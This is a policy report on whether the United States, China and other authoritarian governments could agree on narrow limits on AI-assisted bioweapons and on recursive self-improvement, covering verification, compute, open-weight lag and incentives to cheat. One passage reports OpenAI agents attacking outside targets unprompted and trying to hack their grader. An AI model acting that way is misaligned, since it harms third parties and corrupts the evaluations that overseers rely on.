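# Could Authoritarian Governments Join Narrow Agreements on AI-Assisted Bioweapons and Self-Improving AI?

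## The proposal and the terms it uses

A narrow agreement on artificial intelligence is one in which states limit one or a few named AI capabilities without restricting the rest of their competition. Two capabilities it could limit are helping people make biological weapons and building better AI systems with little human involvement. The United States and China lead in AI, so any such agreement would need both. They distrust each other, compete for military and economic advantage, and disagree about how a country should be run. The question is whether they could still agree on these two limits.

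In 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argued for limits of this kind. He also argued that the United States should keep China from getting the best AI chips, so his position does not depend on trusting the Chinese government, which he calls authoritarian. In this report, an authoritarian government is one that voters cannot remove in free elections and that no independent court or press restrains.

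### Terms

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task when they use an AI system. A trained virologist who asks a chatbot for a textbook protocol gains almost nothing, but a student whom the chatbot talks through every failed step in the laboratory might gain a great deal. Developers try to limit uplift with safeguards, meaning training, filters and access rules that stop a model from helping with such tasks.

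Such safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it and nobody can recall it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and copies downloaded then will keep working whatever DeepSeek or the Chinese government later decides.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that made the cyber risk of such systems plain in the first half of 2026. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10²¹ in a hundred days, so ten thousand such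 chips running at that rate for a hundred days supply a little under 10²⁶ FLOP. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them or refuse to sell them, which it cannot do with an idea for a better algorithm.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. For example, a model could design the experiments and write the training code for its successor, which could then do the same job faster for the next model.

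Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. A satellite photograph of missile silos is a simple example of such evidence. Verification is rarely this simple for AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on verification technology, which would allow parties that distrust each other to make agreements.

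### How Amodei's position developed

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026) defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. Amodei thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. He wanted governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", starting with limited rules and moving to stronger ones if the evidence justified them.

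Biological weapons were among Dario Amodei's most pressing worries. Making one has required knowledge that few people have. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes his fear that "a genius in everyone's pocket" would remove that barrier. Anthropic had already added filters that detect and block outputs related to bioweapons, which made up close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. Amodei urged other companies to take similar steps and governments to legislate. He also feared that governments might use AI as a weapon and for repression. He argued that restricting chip sales to China would give democracies a "buffer" in which to build the technology more carefully.

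In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* expanded the buffer idea into a proposal for a global coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, help defend each other, and reject AI-powered repression at home. Amodei argued that a country three years behind in AI might face its rival as medieval swordsmen would face Marines of the Second World War, and that AI could make autocratic repression permanent. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would. But a government that relies on AI to watch and silence its citizens would not meet those standards, so the plan offered little on limits that China itself would have to keep.

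That gap is where the September essay comes in. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, now wanted the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack into the program that graded them. He proposed three steps:

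1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

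For China, Amodei broke the last step into four ascending levels. According to Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional writing in The New Indian Express (*Who gets to set AI's speed?*), the lowest is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and the highest is a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on RSI, which Amodei modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, where Washington and Moscow bargained over missile numbers. Sinha doubts that this precedent applies to AI, because satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre could tell whether its machines were building the next model or helping people cook dinner.

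Amodei ranked the two limits the same way in his spoken remarks. In an interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he said the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to produce weapons for bioterrorism. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as saying in that interview, "Even the Chinese don't want that." That September, he also said he hoped Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons when they met later in the month. He described cooperation on a speed limit for AI progress as the longer-term aim, which he expected to be very difficult because both militaries have reasons to press ahead.

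Amodei's essay calls for both cooperating with China and denying it chips, and both would give American companies more time for safety work. In a passage that Shultz also quotes, he wrote that these companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes. If the lead is nine months, they can spend up to nine months on safety work without falling behind, and chip controls that stretched the lead to fifteen months would add six more. If they slow down by more than their lead, he argued, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Those projects would run the risks that the American companies had been avoiding, and if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Only an agreement with China would let the companies slow down by more than their lead, since a rival that also slows down does not catch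 up. He therefore said that pacing on a global scale "will require cooperation with China", as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) kept both parts of this policy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Most of the essay concerns American legislation, but it also partly explains what a "speed limit" would involve. Amodei treats RSI as a spectrum. At one end, companies use models to write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other end, which he calls full RSI, models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. To avoid full RSI, he suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable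 new model to improve future ones.

### A halt, a coalition or a narrow agreement

A general halt would stop all frontier development, harmless as well as dangerous. Lifland (2026) argues for something close to this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Lifland's view, the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume only if the talks fail and Beijing seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing to China. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

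Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that careful developers can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that the first reason seems to count only against a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. That is a fair request, especially because a full pause is at the top of Amodei's own ladder.

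The June coalition, by contrast, asks nothing of China. It can therefore start without China's consent, but Chinese developers would be limited only by the chips they have.

A narrow agreement requires the two governments to agree on very little. Bill Bishop sets out the idea in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. He would have the two countries take up only risks that threaten both, that neither can fully fend off alone, and that both want to prevent even while they remain strategic competitors. His list includes catastrophic biological risks, the safety of frontier models, and the reporting of AI incidents. He says the two governments do not need to share a political system or a philosophy of regulation.

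A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons fits this description well. An engineered pathogen would spread across borders, and a government can give up AI help in making one without giving up anything else it wants from AI. A speed limit on RSI fits less well. It covers a single capability, but that capability drives progress in all the others, including military ones, so a state that accepts the limit accepts slower progress across the whole AI competition. This partly explains why Amodei hoped for the ban within weeks but saw the speed limit as a distant prospect.

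### Objections to the coalition and to the language

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a commentary for the Toda Peace Institute, objects that the June plan reaches too few countries and lacks legitimacy. A biological weapon designed with a frontier model threatens people whichever side their government is on. Verification requires access to the places where the risk is, and a coalition of friendly states has access mainly to its own members. Countries outside the coalition have also had no part in writing the rules, although many developing countries are among the most exposed because their health systems and cyber defences are weak. Ryan points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which states designed for rivals as well as friends. He proposes starting a process on verification in the UN General Assembly and giving authority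 over the most dangerous systems to a body with broader backing than any one coalition.

I think a coalition's reach is limited, because it cannot verify conduct in countries that stay outside it. Amodei in effect conceded this when he later turned to authoritarian governments in September.

A bargain between the United States and China would be little more legitimate than the coalition, because the developing countries Ryan has in mind would not take part in those negotiations either.

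Other critics object to Amodei's choice of words. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter printed in The Straits Times of Singapore on 24 September 2026, Falcucci thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after calling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He cites research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats, though he admits that it studied the public and not the leaders who decide. He accepts that the case for export controls may be sound, but advises talking first about what both sides stand to lose. Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint about the January essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He supports export controls but does not believe that an aggressively adversarial framing leads to good outcomes.

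Events in September give this objection only modest support. China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, but in the same month the White House announced steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei applauds in his November essay. A company executive's language evidently did not stop the two governments from talking, though the same language from a president might do more harm.

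Amodei argues in his defence that the danger is real and that a policy that ignored it would fail. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed the September essay in general terms, but none of them addressed its proposals on China, according to TVN24's Polish news report *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*.

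Views differ on how the chip controls would affect a negotiation. Fist and colleagues expect a longer American lead to increase Washington's leverage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, warns that China will not sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and he would use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual one. The disagreement hardly matters for a bioweapons ban, which would not require China to accept second place in anything. It matters a great deal for a speed limit on RSI, because Amodei wants to keep the chip controls whatever happens in the talks, and a threat gives China little reason to sign if it expects the same treatment afterward.

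## Which governments would have to join

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would need fewer members than a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons. RSI at the frontier requires a very large stock of chips and a staff of experienced researchers. Few countries have both, and that group changes slowly. The bioweapons ban would have to include every country where a developer could train a dangerously helpful model and publish its weights, because a single release would make the model available to everyone. The number of these countries grows whenever training gets cheaper.

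### Where the chips are

The research group Epoch AI estimates national shares of AI compute from customs records and production data. *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18 percent in all other countries. The American share is rising and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but many of them are weak.

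Frontier training is even more concentrated. In a chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated training compute. The leading developers come from the same two countries. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159, and the best Chinese models, from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, scored between 150 and 152.

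On these numbers, an RSI agreement needs only two governments to sign it. But the American government would have to bind the companies that own AI compute as well as those that develop AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. It also finds that a lot of the world's compute is not used by the top frontier developers, so a limit that covered only those developers would not apply to others who rented the remaining compute.

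China also gets some of its computing power from abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the computing power available to China at the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies reach about a million of those through foreign cloud services. The study projects 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million abroad, which would raise the foreign share from a little over a fifth to nearly a third. These estimates are rough, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats the total as an open question and uses two separate methods just to estimate a range. But if the projected trend is right, inspectors who saw every data centre in China would still miss a growing share of Chinese AI work, so the countries that host those machines would have to cooperate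 too, whether or not they sign an agreement.

### How long an agreement among the leaders would hold

For uplift, the key question is how soon someone outside the agreement can publish a model as capable as the ones its members are guarding. Several groups have measured something close to this. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, both in general and, in *Open-weight models*, on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the British government's AI Security Institute's (AISI) own cyber tests. The Institute for Progress compared Chinese models with American ones.

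| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, general capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |
| Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | Leading Chinese and American models | About 6.5 months |

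None of these measured biology, and AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other capabilities. The true lag may also be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the lag is almost twice what the public ones show, which would make Epoch AI's four months nearly eight. It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag in general capability has grown slightly since October 2025, while AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. AISI does not claim that open models will soon repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint test of Moonshot's later Kimi K3 by AISI and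 its American counterpart. They found that it was the best open-weight model at cyber attacks but far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not block the attacks.

If only American developers kept a limit on uplift, it would hold for roughly four to eight months after each advance, until a Chinese company published an equivalent model. AISI treats this lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. At least some software can be patched in months, but building up vaccine production or systems to screen for dangerous DNA orders takes longer, so the lag is less useful against a pathogen.

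Safe practices have to reach every relevant developer, including those outside American jurisdiction. Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, calls this "the adoption problem". *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler 2025) was written just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which the company could not rule out significant help to ordinary people trying to make a bioweapon. Adler expected other developers to match it within months. In January 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scores 148 on Epoch AI's general index, against 143 for Claude Opus 4. The margins of error overlap and the index does not test biological knowledge, but open-weight models are probably no longer far below the level that worried Anthropic.

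If China joined the agreement, the time available would depend on how soon another country could build comparable models. Nobody seems to have measured that lag, but the computing power required gives some idea of it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About 670 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could supply that in a hundred days, or about 2,000 if they ran at a third of full speed. This excludes failed experiments and researchers' salaries, but many governments and a good number of companies could obtain a few thousand chips. GPT-5, which scores about the same, took roughly eleven times as much compute by Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimate.

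More efficient methods further increase the number of governments that would have to join. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to better selection of its training data. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier performance within a year.

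The leaders can slow this down by limiting distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation saves newcomers a lot of effort. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that, without it, America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months, twice its actual lead. Chinese officials reject the accusation that Chinese companies distill models maliciously. If the estimate is even roughly right, members might make an uplift agreement last months longer by stopping outsiders from training on their models' outputs.

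A limit on recursive self-improvement raises Amodei's worry about slowing down while a rival does not. If members halved their pace, a country six months behind that kept going at full speed would catch up in a year. Only China currently has the compute to try this, so it would have to join from the start, while almost every other country could join later.

### What each authoritarian government brings, and what others can offer or withhold

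China matters to both agreements because it is the only rival with frontier developers and the home of the leading open-weight models. Foreign leverage over China comes mostly from hardware. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to supply about 65 percent of China's compute in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Smuggling has weakened this leverage. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute at the time. Epoch AI also notes that current American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in foreign data centres. Washington could still threaten to end that access or promise to preserve it. Beijing has leverage too, because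 a ban on AI help with bioweapons would achieve very little while Chinese companies remain free to publish their models' weights.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have chips because the United States allows it. In November 2025 the American government authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). That is many times what Kimi K2.5 needed, so either country could plausibly publish capable models of its own as well as host other people's. Much larger expansion is planned, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* forecasts more than six gigawatts of data centre capacity in the region by 2030. The war in Iran has put some of that investment at risk, although Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, judges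 that the Gulf's advantages have survived it.

The United States has strong leverage over both governments for now. Its chip approvals came with controls to keep China from using the hardware, according to KrASIA's *US approves chip exports to Middle East*, and Washington could attach a rule on RSI or on publishing weights to the next batch. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's CSET, cautions that there may be little time left for such partnerships as China improves its own chips and expands its cloud services abroad. A Gulf government that could buy comparable chips from Huawei would have less reason to accept American conditions. Neither government is known to have taken a public position on limiting uplift or RSI. Both have accepted rules on who may use their machines, which is a start on verification, but these rules do not cover what their own developers build.

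Russia has said more, mostly in general terms. After meeting Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders, Vladimir Putin said that all three had agreed to pay attention to certain uses of AI in order to prevent security threats. The state news agency's report, ПРАЙМ's *Лидеры России, Китая и США договорились о безопасности использования ИИ* (2026), names no specific uses or limits. The same day, Putin claimed that Russia has a global advantage in AI, according to RT's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026), but the compute figures do not support this.

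A week later, at a conference run by the state-controlled bank Sberbank, he was more specific. Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* reports that he wanted to define which actions AI agents may not take without human supervision, but opposed "excessive restrictions". He also insisted that Russia set its own requirements for the security and behaviour of its models, so that no foreigner could switch everything off at the press of a button. If Russia holds to this, it might sign a ban that it enforces at home, but it would probably refuse one that let outsiders test its models. Moscow is also wary of American intentions. Sputnik Србија's *Москва* (2026) describes its worry that the Trump administration's new official term for AI, "super intelligence", is part of a drive for technological dominance.

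Threatening to withhold advanced chips would put little new pressure on Russia, since American controls already deny it them, so other governments would have to offer it something instead. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* reports that Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's investment envoy, says Chinese and even American counterparts are interested in joint projects, including data centres. Russia wants these projects more than its partners need them, so they could reasonably ask for a commitment in return.

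North Korea is under the same chip controls and has even less to lose. It has no known position on limiting AI. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that customers can use AI chips remotely, in a data centre in another country, without owning them. Anyone with an internet connection can also copy published model weights. The United States has accused Russia and North Korea of maintaining biological weapons programmes, which both deny, so a promise from either not to use AI for such weapons would be hard to rely on. The practical way to limit what they gain is for cloud companies to check their customers and for American and Chinese developers to keep dangerous models unpublished.

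### Two parties first, or a treaty open to all

China Books Review's *Before parity*, written in the spring of 2026, argues for starting with Washington and Beijing. It proposes that they declare a joint interest in keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities from non-state actors and extend their existing agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to AI-accelerated biological threats. When a model on either side crosses a defined threshold, its owner would allow a period for defences to catch up. The essay offers much less hope for a broader settlement. It predicts no credible talks on governance and control until China has comparable capabilities, as the Soviet Union did before nuclear arms control. That would delay a limit on how fast AI may improve itself far more than a ban on AI help with bioweapons.

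In July 2026, Russia, China and more than 25 other countries signed an agreement to found a world organisation for cooperation on AI, according to Sputnik International's *Russia, China, 25 More States Sign Agreement to Create World AI Cooperation* (2026). A treaty negotiated in such a body would answer Ryan's complaint that outsiders get no say in the rules, and states that helped to write a ban have more reason to enforce it on their own developers. But negotiations among dozens of governments take years, and open-weight models catch up with the leading models in months. Agreeing to cooperate on AI is also a much looser commitment than banning a capability, and doesn't require countries to give anything up.

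For recursive self-improvement, an agreement between just the United States and China is better than a broader one. Adding fifty countries that cannot do frontier research would slow the talks without removing any danger. The United States can bring in the countries that host data centers through the terms of its chip sales, and China could do the same with its own customers.

Neither a deal between the United States and China nor a ban open to all countries would be enough on its own to stop AI from helping people make bioweapons. A deal between the two leaders could be quick and would cover the models most likely to be dangerous first, but it would start to lose value as soon as a developer in a third country caught up. The sensible order is for the two to agree first and then immediately open the ban to everyone, offering access to their chips and cloud services as an incentive to join.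 They would also have to tighten their controls at home. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models checks certain closed models for cyber risk and reportedly does not cover open-weight ones. The United States could hardly ask the United Arab Emirates or Russia to control the publication of weights while its own review excludes open-weight models.

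## Why a rival government would keep or break a limit

A signature from the US or Chinese government would mean little if that government expected to do better by secretly breaking the limit. Each would therefore want to know whether the other has selfish reasons to comply. A short calculation shows which facts determine whether it does.

### When cheating pays

Suppose two governments both keep an agreement, and count that outcome as zero for each. One of them then considers cheating. If the other side does not notice in time, the cheater gains G. If the other side does notice in time, the cheater loses L, for example through sanctions or a cut in its chip supply. "In time" means before the cheater has secured what it wanted, so a discovery that comes too late counts as no discovery. If p is the probability of timely detection, the cheater can expect

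(1 − p) × G − p × L

Compliance pays when this is zero or less, which is the case when

p ≥ G / (G + L)

The gain from cheating on an RSI agreement might be large. If G = 10 and L = 5, p must be at least 10/15, or about 0.67, to deter cheating. An even chance of detection would not be enough, because the cheater would still expect to gain 2.5. For an agreement on AI help with biological weapons, the gain from cheating might be small. If G = 1 and L is still 5, p needs to be only 1/6, or about 0.17, and a cheater facing an even chance of detection would expect to lose 2.

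These numbers are fictitious. Only the ratio of G to L affects the threshold, so lowering the RSI threshold to 0.17 by punishment alone would require raising L from 5 to 50. The true G for RSI depends on how much faster AI improves once AI does the research, and how quickly a government could turn a lead in models into military power. The true G for bioweapons depends on whether a government wants such weapons at all, and whether its own scientists already know how to make them. L depends on what the other side can take away and whether it does.

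That last condition may not hold. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If the injured side punished only half of the violations it detected and let the cheater keep its gain in the other half, even a cheater certain of detection would expect a net gain of 2.5 in the RSI example, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. In the bioweapons example, the threshold would double to 1/3, which is still modest.

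### What monitoring gives away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why two governments often do not agree to more monitoring, even when violations are hard to detect.

In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other watches it. The watching state can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. An agreement spares both sides the cost of that contest, and the saving, S, can go to the first state as a reward for complying. In each period, secret arming succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Success becomes public at once, so the cheater forfeits the reward in both cases. Let D be what the cheater gains by having the weapon, compared with what it would get as punishment. Leaving out the cost of arming and the discounting of later periods, the agreement holds when

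(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × D

This version of the calculation also accounts for how quickly secret arming could succeed. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that S is 5 and D is 10. If secret arming has a one in ten chance of succeeding in each period, τ needs to be about 0.11. If the chance is three in ten, τ needs to be about 0.43, even though the prize is no bigger. Recursive self-improvement would be a bad case, because accelerating progress would leave less and less time for anyone to notice the secret work.

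Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the state could let inspectors in everywhere and lose nothing. But real inspectors also see things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. An agreement therefore needs enough openness for the watching state to be confident of compliance, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. The monitored state foresees this risk and refuses to be that open. If confidence in compliance requires that much openness, no agreement is possible.

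Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. Britain resisted inspections of its other forces, partly because inspectors would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down. In the 1980s the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower access, and American negotiators devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

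These are case studies, so they are stronger evidence that officials worried about exposure than that this worry decided the outcome. Hostile governments have many other reasons to reject a treaty.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons. They scored each on how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Wide use matters because inspectors will see much more than the technology they came to inspect.

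| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: satellites could do most of the checking | Warships and aircraft: intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Limits are harder to agree on when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and when armies and businesses use it widely. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to look inside. Governments tolerate this because the plant is separate from the rest of their forces, and inspectors learn little there about tanks or aircraft. Satellites lost that separation once armies and businesses both depended on them, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite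 could also sabotage one. American and Soviet negotiators then failed three times to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement on a technology that is widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail for the same reasons. They scored the cases based on their own reading, and Vaynman co-wrote both papers, so *Dual Use Deception* is not an independent check on the earlier theory. Still, its prediction for AI is plausible, at least for RSI.

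A limit on RSI would run into both difficulties. As Sinha objected, RSI looks like ordinary commercial work from outside, so an inspector would need to know what the machines were computing. Sharing that information would expose training methods that are valuable to competitors and perhaps to the armed forces.

A limit on uplift is easier to check if it covers the models that developers release to the public. A tester can put dangerous questions to a finished model without learning how the developer built it, and can download an open-weight model without permission. The limit would also block only a tiny part of a model's uses, although vaccine researchers ask some of the same questions as attackers. Checking whether a government runs an unrestricted copy in its own weapons laboratory is far harder, because inspectors would have to enter military sites and the government would have the usual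 reasons to keep them out.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might agree to limit behaviour that others can observe when they cannot verify a capability. A ban on releasing models that help with bioweapons comes close to this. But other governments can react to a violation only after the damage, and nobody can withdraw published model weights.

### What changes when a government is authoritarian

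An authoritarian government has to guard against its own elites and citizens as well as foreign armies, and inspections can make it more vulnerable to all of them. Coe and Vaynman's example is Iraq under Saddam Hussein, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The most contested sites were Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

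China is far stronger than Iraq was, and has much less reason to fear an American-backed coup. But a Chinese data centre might run police surveillance systems alongside commercial training, and the Chinese government would then want to keep foreigners out even if no one there was breaking an agreement. Refusing an inspection would therefore be weaker evidence of cheating than American officials might assume.

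Secrecy also lowers p. Outsiders learn a lot about American AI companies from the press, the courts and the companies' own employees. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His post had 170 million views by the time Smith (2026) reproduced it in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. A Chinese researcher who accused a Chinese laboratory of breaking an international agreement would take a much greater personal risk. Information does leak from dictatorships, but their rivals cannot count on it. The world discovered much of what Iraq had concealed only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

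According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States believed during the Cold War that its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it favoured inspections while the Soviet Union resisted them. An AI agreement could easily cause the same dispute, because inspectors would need more access in China than in the United States to reach the same p on both sides, and Beijing could call this unfair.

Other features of authoritarian rule make compliance easier. Few legislators or judges can block an agreement, and the government can order companies to obey it. The same powers let a government abandon an agreement quickly or tell a company to cheat secretly. These powers mean that China could keep a limit, but not that it would want to. Hanania, an American commentator, asks why a state so willing to use force against anything it considers harmful is not already slowing down AI research. Its leaders may not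 find the danger convincing, or they may see no point in slowing down while American companies keep advancing rapidly.

Authoritarian governments may also have more to gain from breaking a limit. Amodei argued in his January essay that autocracies depend on people to carry out their orders, that people are sometimes unwilling to be cruel enough, and that AI would remove this restraint. If he is right, a government that relies on repression has an extra reason to break a limit on general AI progress, but it gains nothing extra from letting chatbots help terrorists.

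Research is divided on whether autocracies break treaties more often than democracies, and two of the best-known studies concern military alliances, not arms control. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) studied alliance commitments tested by wars between 1816 and 1944. It found that non-democracies were more likely than democracies to break their promises, and major powers more likely than minor ones. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch's *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) looked at whether states came to the aid of allies at war and found democracies less dependable. It argues that democratic politics brings new leaders and majorities to power, who may not want to keep an old promise.

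Neither result transfers easily to AI. An ally's failure to join a war is obvious, but a government would try to break an AI limit in secret. Governments also choose which treaties to sign, so a good record may only mean that a government signs treaties that require little of it. Leeds's finding about major powers would count against the United States as well as China. Coe and Vaynman predict that arms control should be easier between two open societies than when at least one is closed, but they leave it to others to test this.

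### Whether a shared danger is enough

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the two governments can hold serious talks without trusting each other, as long as both understand how bad it would be to lose control of frontier AI. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule.

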